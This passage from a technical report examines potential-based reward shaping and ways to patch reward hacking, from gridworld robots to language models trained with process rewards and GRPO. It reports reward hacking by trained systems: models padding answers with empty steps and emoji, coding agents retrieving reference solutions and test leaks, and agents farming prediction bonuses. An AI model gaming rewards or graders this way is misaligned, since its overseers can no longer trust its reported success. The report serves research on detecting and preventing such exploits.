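On the wall task with the narrower view, seven of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential learned well, and the other three never learned. Almost all of those three agents' training episodes ran out of time, and when they always took their preferred action, they went in loops. All ten unshaped agents learned this task, as did all ten with the same potential and the wider view.

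The obvious suspect was the bonus of about 0.01 per step that this potential gives an agent for staying at the start. It comes from the second of two parts of the shaping reward:

F = (Φ(s') − Φ(s)) + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The first part is progress. The second, the *per-step term*, is positive when potentials are negative, even if the agent only turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. It shrinks as the agent gets closer to the goal. This term is harmless to the discounted objective, but it changes the individual rewards that PPO learns from. In the three failed runs, the agent collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward when an episode timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 when it reached the goal.

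To test this explanation, the researchers trained ten more agents with every non-terminal potential raised by 1. This turned the per-step term into a small penalty, so standing still no longer earned anything. Two of the ten still never learned. Among the eight that did, the undiscounted shaping reward was −0.61 to −0.85 for timeouts and −0.10 to −0.16 for successes, so finishing was better by this measure too. Yet across all ten agents, 47% of test episodes contained loops, compared with 41% before the change, so the per-step term alone doesn't explain the loops.

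Raising the potentials also made the shaping reward on the last step into the goal about −0.92, since the shortest path takes 12 steps. The task reward for reaching the goal in 20 steps is about 0.94, so the two rewards nearly cancelled on that step. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of episodes, compared with three before the change.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes, which they did not test. One is that the critic can't learn V − Φ from such a small view. Two places that look identical to the agent may have potentials of −0.8 and −0.3, but the critic must give both the same value, so it can't cancel the potential in either. The other is that their program rescales rewards during training, which also changes the size of the shaping reward. The loops may also be partly due to chance, because learning scores with the shortest-path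 potential and with no shaping did not differ statistically significantly on this task (p = 0.22).

### Speed and ease of tuning

In another recent experiment, one potential disrupted learning while another helped on the same task. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a *shield*, a backup policy that takes over when the main policy proposes an action too likely to break a safety rule. The backup policy learns from a cost for breaking the rule, and the researchers added potentials to that cost in a test on one grid. A small automaton tracked how close the agent was to a violation.

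The first potential, calculated automatically, increased the penalty for moving closer to a violation. It made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. The second potential was the number of steps needed to return the automaton to its starting state, and the agent learned the optimal policy with it. The researchers repeated the test with an ordinary Q-learner that subtracts a weighted penalty for violations from its reward. The first potential made this agent so cautious that it earned no reward at all, while the second improved both its safety and its reward.

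However, the theorem does not cover the second potential. The theorem requires a bounded potential, and the paper defines this one as infinite in states where the agent has broken the rule.

In an older benchmark, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They compared using the basic rewards alone with adding hints about upright posture, body height and leg position, either as direct bonuses at every step or as potentials. Faster learning was not the main benefit of using potentials.

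Over ten runs each, the agents with potentials learned only slightly faster and ended with slightly higher returns. Their results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct bonuses and 2.03 for the basic rewards alone. The methods differed most clearly when the researchers changed the weight of each hint from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Large direct bonuses made the robot neglect running to pursue the hint, while the potentials worked about equally well across most of the range.

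Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula because learning was unstable with it, and they acknowledge that this gives up the exact guarantee. With the agent's discount factor of 0.99, leaving out γ adds an extra reward only a hundredth the size of a direct bonus with the same weight. The robot was still much freer to depart from the designers' hints than it was with the direct bonus. The designers had hand-picked a body height of 0.60 meters. With the direct bonus, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 meters, and with the potential it ran at 0.639 meters and earned more of the basic reward.

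## Does the repair carry over to language models rewarded step by step?

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and some now reward individual steps of a model's reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to frame text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Each action adds one *token* (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. The reward normally comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer. The discount factor is commonly 1 because every response is finite.

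A language model's text only grows, so the model can't loop back to an earlier state. But if every step of reasoning earns a reward, it can collect more by padding its answer with extra steps, just as the cyclist did by riding more laps.

Because a language model's text only grows, every state has exactly one history. If we let Φ be the total reward earned so far, any step rewards can be written as Φ(s') − Φ(s), the correct potential form when γ is 1. The form alone therefore doesn't rule out any exploits. All the protection comes from Grześ's rule that the potential must be zero where the episode stops. A model that has earned 2.3 for its steps must lose 2.3 at the end, or padding the text can increase its total reward.

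### Padding for process rewards

A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a solution. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added these scores to the reward for a correct answer and used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. To label the steps, they had a language model write eight continuations from each one, and counted the step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. An empty step added to a good partial solution rarely prevents the model from reaching the right answer, so it can get a high score.

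The model learned to write many such steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and so on, and later only single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each. The whole response earned 146.42, while a correct answer was worth 5. On the MATH benchmark, the model solved 24.9% of problems before training. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With process rewards added, accuracy was 11.2% after the first pass through the data.

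Other groups have run into the same behavior:

- In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques learned to repeat identical ones. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.
- In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result.
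- *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. Its remedy subtracts 0.3 from the reward of a response that goes around in circles without reaching the answer.

The video-editing study fixed the problem by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between the 20th and 30th updates. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, only slightly above the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone. Like PIES, this schedule leaves the incentive in place until the bonus is gone.

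### Does taking differences satisfy the theorem?

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* replaces each step's score with min(score − η, 0). A step that scores at or above the threshold η gets zero and any other step is penalized, so extra steps can't raise the total. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's, except for the last two steps. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the reward for a correct answer already covers it.

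Suppose a solution has three steps, scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. For comparison, the last row of this table uses a proper potential, which is 0 at the prompt, 0.9 after the first step, 0.6 after the second and 0 at the end. The last column inserts ten empty steps, each scored 0.9, before the final step.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Total with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
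| Clip, η = 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Delta | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Potential | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Delta looks like potential-based shaping and removes the incentive to pad, but it doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem. Gao and colleagues prove that its rewards add up to the score of the first step. This total is at most 1, but it varies between responses. Suppose one opening to a solution scores 1.0 and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time, while another scores 0.4 and succeeds 60% of the time. If a correct answer earns 5, the first opening is worth 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and the second 0.4 + 3 = 3.4, so the model should choose the one that succeeds less often. A proper potential would add the same amount to both.

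A second, less visible difference is that Delta's reward for a step depends on the next step, which the model hasn't written yet. When a learner credits each step with the rewards from that point on, every step before the last gets its own score plus the reward for correctness, and the last step gets only the reward for correctness. A model that could finish now would therefore get up to 1 more credit by writing another empty step first. Training with Delta still stayed stable for all five passes through the data, so this incentive was apparently too weak to matter.

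The repairs prevented the damage, but the process rewards then added little to accuracy. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct solved 30.7% of the MATH problems with Delta and 31.4% with both repairs, compared with 30.6% when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models. Across all six, using both repairs changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when each model always chose its most likely next token. The gains were somewhat larger, 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers at random.

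### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame adding up step scores. When people use a process reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, they usually rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule in training. Every step up to the worst one gets credit equal to the worst score, and later steps get none. The three-step solution above is then worth 0.6 with or without the padding.

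In practice, their program computes a weighted sum in which low scores count far more than high ones. With the paper's settings, the example's total is 0.64, and the ten empty steps raise it to 0.71. Padding can still raise the total a little, but never above the best single score.

When step rewards were summed as usual, training a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after 25 updates, even when the reward included correct answers for some of the problems. In one example, steps that discussed the problem scored higher than steps that tried to solve it, so the model was learning to plan without solving anything. When the minimum step reward replaced the sum, training remained stable for over 200 updates.

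Taking the minimum is not potential-based shaping, because it changes which solutions rank highest. When the process reward model supplies the only reward, there is also no separate task reward for shaping to preserve. Nor can taking the minimum correct the model's scores. After about 270 updates on process rewards alone, the language model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these responses high scores because it scores each step without the text that follows. In this report's terms, that exploit comes from the task reward.

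Cheng and colleagues got their best result by supplying correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The resulting model averaged 53.3 over five benchmarks, against 48.3 for a model trained on correct answers alone. Nearly all of the difference comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the scores were 82.5 and 60. On the other four, the averages were 46.0 and 45.3. There is much better evidence that a few known answers prevent the late collapse than that the combination makes a stronger model.

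### When shaping cancels out completely

Many developers now train reasoning models with *group-relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. A response's advantage is

A = (R − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In the basic version, every token in a response gets this same advantage.

Potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero adds rewards that sum to −Φ(prompt) over each response. This sum is the same for every response in a group because they share a prompt. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the prompt has a potential of 0.3, the shaped totals are 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. The average also falls by 0.3 and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage is unchanged and shaping neither harms nor helps here, however good the potential is.

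This gives a quick test for published methods. If a method adds a potential-based reward to whole responses in GRPO and that reward has any effect, the potential at the end of a response can't be zero.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, describe such a method, called DIVER. They want a model to explore different ways of solving a problem, so they measure how much each response differs from the others in its group, either in wording or in the formulas it contains. They use this diversity as the potential and prove that the optimal policy stays the same. In their derivation, the shaping rewards add up to

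γᵀ × diversity of the finished response

They present this as an advantage because the program never has to measure the diversity of unfinished text. But this sum is the leftover term that Grześ warned about, so the method just adds a bonus for a diverse response.

Such a bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose a standard approach to a hard problem succeeds 30% of the time and has a diversity of 0.1, while an unusual one succeeds 20% of the time and has a diversity of 0.8. If γ is 1 and the bonus has a weight of 0.2, the standard approach earns 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 and the unusual one earns 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36.

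Hu and colleagues evidently saw the danger, because they added safeguards that a truly invariant reward wouldn't need in the long run. They cap the bonus, reduce its weight during training and give it only for correct responses. The last safeguard was essential, because when they gave the bonus for all responses, the model wrote longer and longer texts to collect it and its accuracy dropped sharply. In the example, giving the bonus only for correct responses restores the right order, with the unusual approach receiving 0.232 and the other 0.306. But if the unusual approach succeeded 28% of the time, it would receive about 0.325, and the order would be wrong again.

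DIVER did work as an exploration method. Its best version averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for the best rival that the researchers trained themselves. But those gains depend on the bonus affecting how responses compare with one another, and a reward covered by the theorem would not affect that comparison. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the same construction with a score for the quality of the model's thinking. It also claims invariance, although its shaping rewards add up to the score of the final response.

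### Credit for individual steps

Shaping can make a difference only if the learner gives different steps different credit. The learner can credit each step with all the shaped rewards that follow it, in which case the potential acts as a baseline, as it does for other policy-gradient agents. It can also credit each step with only its own change in potential, added to the advantage of the whole response.

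The second way is more informative but loses the protection of telescoping. In the three-step example, the changes in potential are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6. They sum to zero, but a learner that never adds them up will reinforce the first step and penalize the last, whether or not the answer is correct. This is sensible if the potential accurately estimates the chance of success, because each change then measures how much the step helped. If the potential is a flawed score, training reinforces any step that raises the score, even if the score falls again later.

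Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested the version with accurate potentials. They cut each solution into six segments and had the model write four continuations from each cut. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer to estimate the chance of success, and credited each segment with the change in this estimate. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

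But the continuations made up 91% of all the text the model generated. With the same number of generated tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the new method made only 50, finishing 14.3 points behind. With equal computing time, the new method was 7.8 points behind, and it trailed in all twelve paired runs. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the gap at equal tokens to 6.8 points. These results are strong for small models on short mathematics problems, but the balance could be different where a response takes hours and the final reward provides little information about any one step.

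Step rewards can also do harm when they assign credit accurately. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the step rewards a large weight, and the model's accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Yet the part of each update that only step rewards can supply still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of what would improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model over-optimized the step rewards.

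*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) also rewards changes in estimated accuracy, but notes that most steps don't change it, because a solution usually needs several steps before its prospects improve. The reward is then zero at nearly every step, which is the problem that shaping was supposed to solve. The method therefore adds part of any change in the next few steps to the current step's reward.

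### A tiny bonus that took over

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure in agents that carry out long tasks in simulated environments. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next. It received 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step, so these rewards could add at most 0.1 to an episode, while completing the task earned 10.

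With GRPO in its usual form, every run that kept this bonus failed to learn the task, and nearly all of them collapsed. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. This is equivalent to an agent staring at a blank wall because it is rewarded for accurate predictions.

Such a small reward could do this because of the division by the standard deviation. Suppose all four attempts in a group fail, and their prediction bonuses are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If the designer makes the bonus ten times smaller, the standard deviation shrinks equally, and the advantages don't change. When every attempt fails, the bonus is almost the only thing that distinguishes them, so whatever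 its size, it controls the update. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agents collapsed with all three.

Two conditions of the theorem were missing. The potential depended on the agent's own predictions, and nothing set it to zero at the end. Setting it to zero there would not have been enough, because the potential terms cancel by telescoping only when the rewards are summed, and the program compared the rewards of individual steps, up to 200 at a time, without first adding them up.

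When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as agents without the bonus. No version that used the prediction score as a reward measurably beat a comparable agent without it in ALFWorld or in a simulated shopping task.

### Spreading one score over many tokens

A designer can divide the final score among the tokens instead of adding step rewards. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with the reward model's *attention weights*, the numbers that determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal calculation. If a three-token response scores 5 and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the tokens earn 3, 1.5 and 0.5.

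The method adds almost no computation, since the reward model already computes these attention weights. With it, a small model learned to write positive film reviews in fewer than half the steps it needed with a single final score. In a dialogue task, an automated judge preferred the answers of the model trained this way 69% of the time. But the particular weights may not always matter much. The average reward in that task was 6.55 with attention weights, 6.44 when every token got an equal share, and 5.78 with a single final score.

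Chan and colleagues argue that this is potential-based shaping and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the sum of the attention weights so far. At the end it equals the whole score, not zero. Before the end it depends on tokens the model hasn't written yet, so it isn't a function of the state.

Part of the conclusion still holds, simply because the shares add up to the original score. A complete response therefore receives the same total reward as before, as it would under any other way of dividing the score. But the guarantee can fail for single tokens. Suppose the model is choosing the last token. One choice gives the response a score of 5 and the last token a tenth of that, or 0.5. The other gives the response a score of 4 and the last token half of that, or 2. A learner that credits each token with the rewards from that point on, as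 PPO normally does, will favor the second choice and produce a worse response. The experiments don't show whether this happens often. *SCAR* (2025), which uses a method from game theory to divide the score instead, repeats the claim that attention weights preserve optimality and objects only that they are a rough guide to importance.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains conversational agents and handles the ending correctly by setting the potential to zero at both the start and the end of a conversation. If the outcome is worth 1 and the potential is 0.4 after the first turn and 0.7 after the second, the three turns earn 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The final turn earns the outcome minus the credit already given, so if the conversation fails at the last turn and the outcome is 0, the turns earn 0.4, 0.3 and −0.7. The total always equals the outcome, and the theorem applies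 as long as each potential depends only on the conversation so far.

### Guarantee or inspiration?

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the theorem's conditions in full and allows the potential to depend on the whole history. *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software around a language model. It proves invariance under similar conditions, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the final result.

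Other papers use the shaping formula without its guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats it as a "normative model" of good feedback on proof steps, but explicitly disclaims formal optimality because the true value of an unfinished proof is unknown. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state and turns their differences into advantages. *SHAPE* (2026) does something similar for segments of reasoning, with a discount that depends on segment length, and reports better results with fewer tokens. Such a discount preserves the ranking of responses only if the return is calculated with the same discount.

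The main change since 2024 is therefore that researchers increasingly use potentials to decide which steps deserve credit, where they can have an effect even in GRPO. The old confusion persists, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping and rates them as harder to hack than models that score only the final answer. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a score for the final answer did no harm, while adding up the step scores led the model to produce emoji.

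### Flattening the reward

The sigmoid method of Fu and colleagues is also called reward shaping, but it doesn't guarantee invariance. It follows two principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. At the start of training, the model's responses score about the same as the reference responses, where the sigmoid is steepest, so the model learns quickly. The sigmoid flattens later, as scores rise, because Fu and colleagues consider very high scores the most open to reward hacking.

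They compared the sigmoid with seven other remedies, using the same 2-billion-parameter model and PPO. These are some of the length-adjusted win rates against the model's own starting point:

| Treatment of the learned score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% |
| Average the weights of several reward models | 60.7% |
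| Rescale to between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference response | 70.8% |

At any given moment, the rescaled version only shifts and stretches the scores, so it leaves the ranking of policies by average score unchanged. It still did almost as well as the sigmoid, so the sigmoid's benefit can't come mainly from reordering those averages.

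A likelier explanation is the size of the reward. PPO training of this kind also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shrinking the learned score without shrinking the penalty gives the penalty more relative weight, so the model stays closer to behavior that the reward model can score reliably. Fu and colleagues found that increasing the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking.

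They themselves emphasize the critic, which has trouble learning to predict very large rewards, and its errors then distort the policy's training. In further tests on four base models, the sigmoid consistently helped PPO and another method that uses a critic. It helped GRPO less, which has no critic and already rescales the scores within each group.

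## How can exploits that shaping cannot remove be patched?

From cell 4, the corridor robot earns 1 by brushing the contact switch or 0.9 by docking properly. To make it dock, a designer has to reverse that ranking, for example by subtracting 0.2 whenever the robot touches the switch without charging. Such a patch can't have shaping's guarantee that the ranking stays the same.

Nothing in R favors this patch over one that subtracts 0.2 for charging the battery. The reason to prefer it comes from outside R: somebody checked the battery and found it empty. A patch is only as good as such evidence about the intended objective, and a mistaken patch can make a good policy look bad. These are the main ways of getting the evidence and using it:

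| Method | What the designer needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize a named behavior | A detector for that behavior | None for other exploits |
| Learn a correction from comparisons of behavior | Human judgments and a reference policy | Under strong assumptions, a result no worse than the reference policy |
| Keep the agent near a trusted policy | A trusted policy on whose behavior the proxy is informative | A lower bound on the change in true reward |
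| Diagnose and rewrite the reward code | A separate measure of success | None |

### Penalties and repairs for known exploits

Osei's penalty for covering dirt is an example of the most direct method. *IR³* (2026) does something similar for language models trained on a learned reward. It splits that reward into a clean part and a part that comes from features identified as hacking. The designer can then drop the hacking part, subtract it, or cap it. With a cap, the penalty grows automatically while hacking is above the limit and shrinks once it is below. The paper offers a guarantee that hacking ends up under the cap, but only for the features the method has identified.

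Sometimes a designer can make the exploit impossible instead of penalizing it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that looked up the reference solution, for example in a project's version history or leftover copies of the code. In one early training run, they did this in 12.33% of all attempts on a set of tasks called CodeWorld, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files from tampering.

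They also had a lenient grader that accepted invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. They added stricter checks, shortened the attempts and gave malformed calls a reward of zero. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. This is good evidence that they fixed the collapses, but it doesn't rule out further leaks, because an agent that exploits a leak can also earn a high and stable reward.

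### Will the agent just find the next exploit?

Suppose the corridor robot can also press the switch with its cable, which earns 0.95. Once the designer penalizes brushing the switch with the robot's body, pressing it with the cable becomes the best policy. The designer has to keep adding patches until no exploit earns more than 0.9.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* states this objection generally. When a penalty blocks the highest-scoring behavior, similar behaviors probably score nearly as high, and some will fall just outside the penalty. Its main example is an AI that maximizes human happiness and plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalize heroin, the AI switches to cocaine, then to a drug that isn't on the list, and then to paying people to administer heroin.

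The objection applies only when the agent is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list the alternatives, and the designer cannot say exactly what counts as a good outcome. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the center square works because no other square is a near-copy of it. Chess is too complicated for a list of good moves, but winning is exactly defined, so a chess program can be rewarded for winning alone.

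Agents have often found a new exploit after a patch. *AI Finds A Way* recounts an experiment with two teams playing hide-and-seek in a simulator. At first the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. This patch worked, but the simulator had other bugs. The seekers later learned to surf on boxes into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the outer walls.

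The same paper describes StarCraft II agents that were rewarded for damaging enemies and let the enemies' shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. In another exploit, agents left the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's competent built-in AI took over the fight. The paper presents the second exploit as happening after the researchers patched the first. However, Jakob Foerster, who contributed the account, places it in the first experiments without reward shaping, so the agents may have been exploiting a different reward, not reacting to the patch.

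Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested repeated patching. They built 72 simulated institutions. Of these, 32 were based on real regulations, without the amendments that had later closed their loopholes. A language model proposed strategies, and a second model simulated and scored the results. After each round, the program wrote a rule against every successful exploit. Training then continued, with any strategy that broke a rule earning zero.

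The trained model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of the real amendments. Patches often closed a shallow version of an exploit but left the underlying mechanism in place, and the model then found subtler loopholes. This strongly supports the objection in domains like this one, where its preconditions hold. It doesn't establish that patching is futile elsewhere, because regulations have unusually many loopholes and the program gave extra reward to strategies that beat the best score so far.

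The best argument for patching exploits one at a time is that a designer needs to block only those that earn more reward than the intended behavior and that training can find. There may be few such exploits. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that played Pokémon Red with a bonus for unfamiliar screens. It stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new images. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The patch was easy to justify and check because it fixed a failure that someone had seen.

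Designers can also look for several exploits before they patch any. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), agents tested the computer-controlled goalie in the ice hockey game NHL26 by looking for shots that it couldn't stop. Repeated runs of ordinary reinforcement learning found nine snapshots and eleven backhands, all from similar positions. The developers would have had to fix the goalie before this method could find anything else. A search that favored shots unlike those already found discovered both kinds of shot and eight other exploits.

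Patching exploits one at a time is therefore reasonable if they share a mechanism that the designer can remove and someone reinspects the agent after each patch. It is much riskier if the agent keeps getting more capable after the last inspection, which is the main concern on the Arbital page. In a comment there, Paul Christiano agrees that maximizing a goal minus ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but doubts that reasonable people will build advanced systems that way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also argues for moving beyond patches for single behaviors. Its alternatives include updating the evaluator as the policy changes and limiting how far the policy can drift.

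### Learning the patch from comparisons

People can often tell which of two runs is better even if they can't define what is wrong with the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgments to construct a patch. Their method is called preference-based reward repair, or PBRR. The agent trains on the proxy reward plus a correction g(s, a, s'), which is a neural network's output for each transition and starts at zero. The designer also supplies a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

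1. Train a policy on the proxy reward plus the current g.
2. Record runs of this policy and of the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Refit g to all the answers so far.

To fit g, the method assumes that the probability of a person preferring run 1 to run 2 is

σ(return of run 1 − return of run 2)

where σ is the sigmoid. In the corridor, the unpatched reward implies that a person would prefer proper docking to brushing with probability σ(0.9 − 1), or about 47.5%. If people actually prefer docking 90% of the time, docking has to lead by about 2.2, so g must change the gap by about 2.3. It can do this by adding reward to docking or by subtracting reward from brushing.

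The choice matters because the better run may not be very good. If the reference robot wanders before it docks and g raises the reward for its whole run, g also rewards wandering. PBRR therefore adds two terms to the quantity it minimizes when fitting g:

- λ₁ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², over pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly
- λ₂ times the average of g(τ)² for the preferred run, over pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly

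g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along run τ. The λ₁ term discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The λ₂ term makes g lower the worse run's score instead of raising the better one's, which suits proxies that overrate bad behavior. Both weights shrink over the rounds so the answers can eventually outweigh these assumptions. Without either term, g rewarded the reference policy's poor actions, and the results were worse and less stable in all four test environments.

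If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least that of the reference policy, according to the theorem that applies most closely to this method. The idea is that people have already compared an unchanged policy's runs with those of the reference policy, and g fits their answers. If the reference policy were better, it would also earn more under the corrected reward, so the trained policy would not be optimal for that reward.

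The theorem assumes that people make no mistakes, compare every possible pair of runs, and judge each run by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. In the experiments, simulated people made random errors and judged runs by their total reward, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Another theorem covers a version with extra exploration, which the experiments did not use. It shows that if the true return is a linear function of known features, the total shortfall from optimal behavior grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

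The four environments were the tomato-watering grid and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and a diabetes patient. In the pandemic simulation, for example, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the agent kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with several alternatives, including learning an entire reward from preferences, and ran each method three times. After two updates, PBRR clearly outperformed every alternative in three environments and matched the best one in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, and it always beat its reference policy.

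The repaired rewards also worked for training new policies with different random seeds. But with longer training on the repaired reward in the diabetes task, the patient's results eventually got worse. The repair had apparently corrected the agent's behavior at the time without preventing it from learning other harmful behavior with more training.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, try to block exploits that nobody has seen yet. They observe that people choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behavior. In normal traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when automated cars learned to maximize average speed, they blocked a highway on-ramp, so that cars on the highway moved freely while those on the ramp never arrived.

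Their definition uses a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable.

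Let P be a policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward, and let T be its gain in true return, measured in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies behave. It is the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state-action pair to how often the base policy does, minus 1, averaged over the new policy's visits. When r is 0.8 and P is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the new policy might be worse than the base policy. The agent should therefore maximize its proxy return minus a multiple of √χ².

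In the corridor, a trusted robot that nearly always docks properly would rarely brush the switch, so the penalty discourages brushing even if the designer never thought of it. It equally discourages useful behavior that the trusted robot rarely tries. The bound also doesn't apply to policies that do things the base policy would never do.

Developers of language models already penalize drift from a starting model, but they usually compare the probabilities of actions. In a long task, small differences in these probabilities can lead to very different states. Suppose the base policy has a 0.01% chance per step of leaving a safe area by a one-way exit, and the new policy has a 1% chance. These probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but after 300 steps the base policy has a 3% chance of having left and the new one has a 95% chance. In the diabetes task, a policy that gave slightly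 less insulin than the base policy ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can provide a bound like theirs. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

They also prefer χ² to the usual KL divergence because it penalizes rare behavior more heavily. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the KL penalty scales with the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, while the χ² penalty scales with the ratio itself. In practice, a second network learns to distinguish the two policies' behavior, and the program uses its output to lower the reward for unusual states and actions.

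These are median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
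| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty on visited states and actions prevented the disaster in every task. In the diabetes task it also closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it closed only about a tenth. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a designer may not have, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that their method worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

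The method also depends on a good base policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it with their own reference policies, which were often weak, PBRR outperformed it. They conclude that a reference policy can be useful for comparison even when it is too poor to stay close to.

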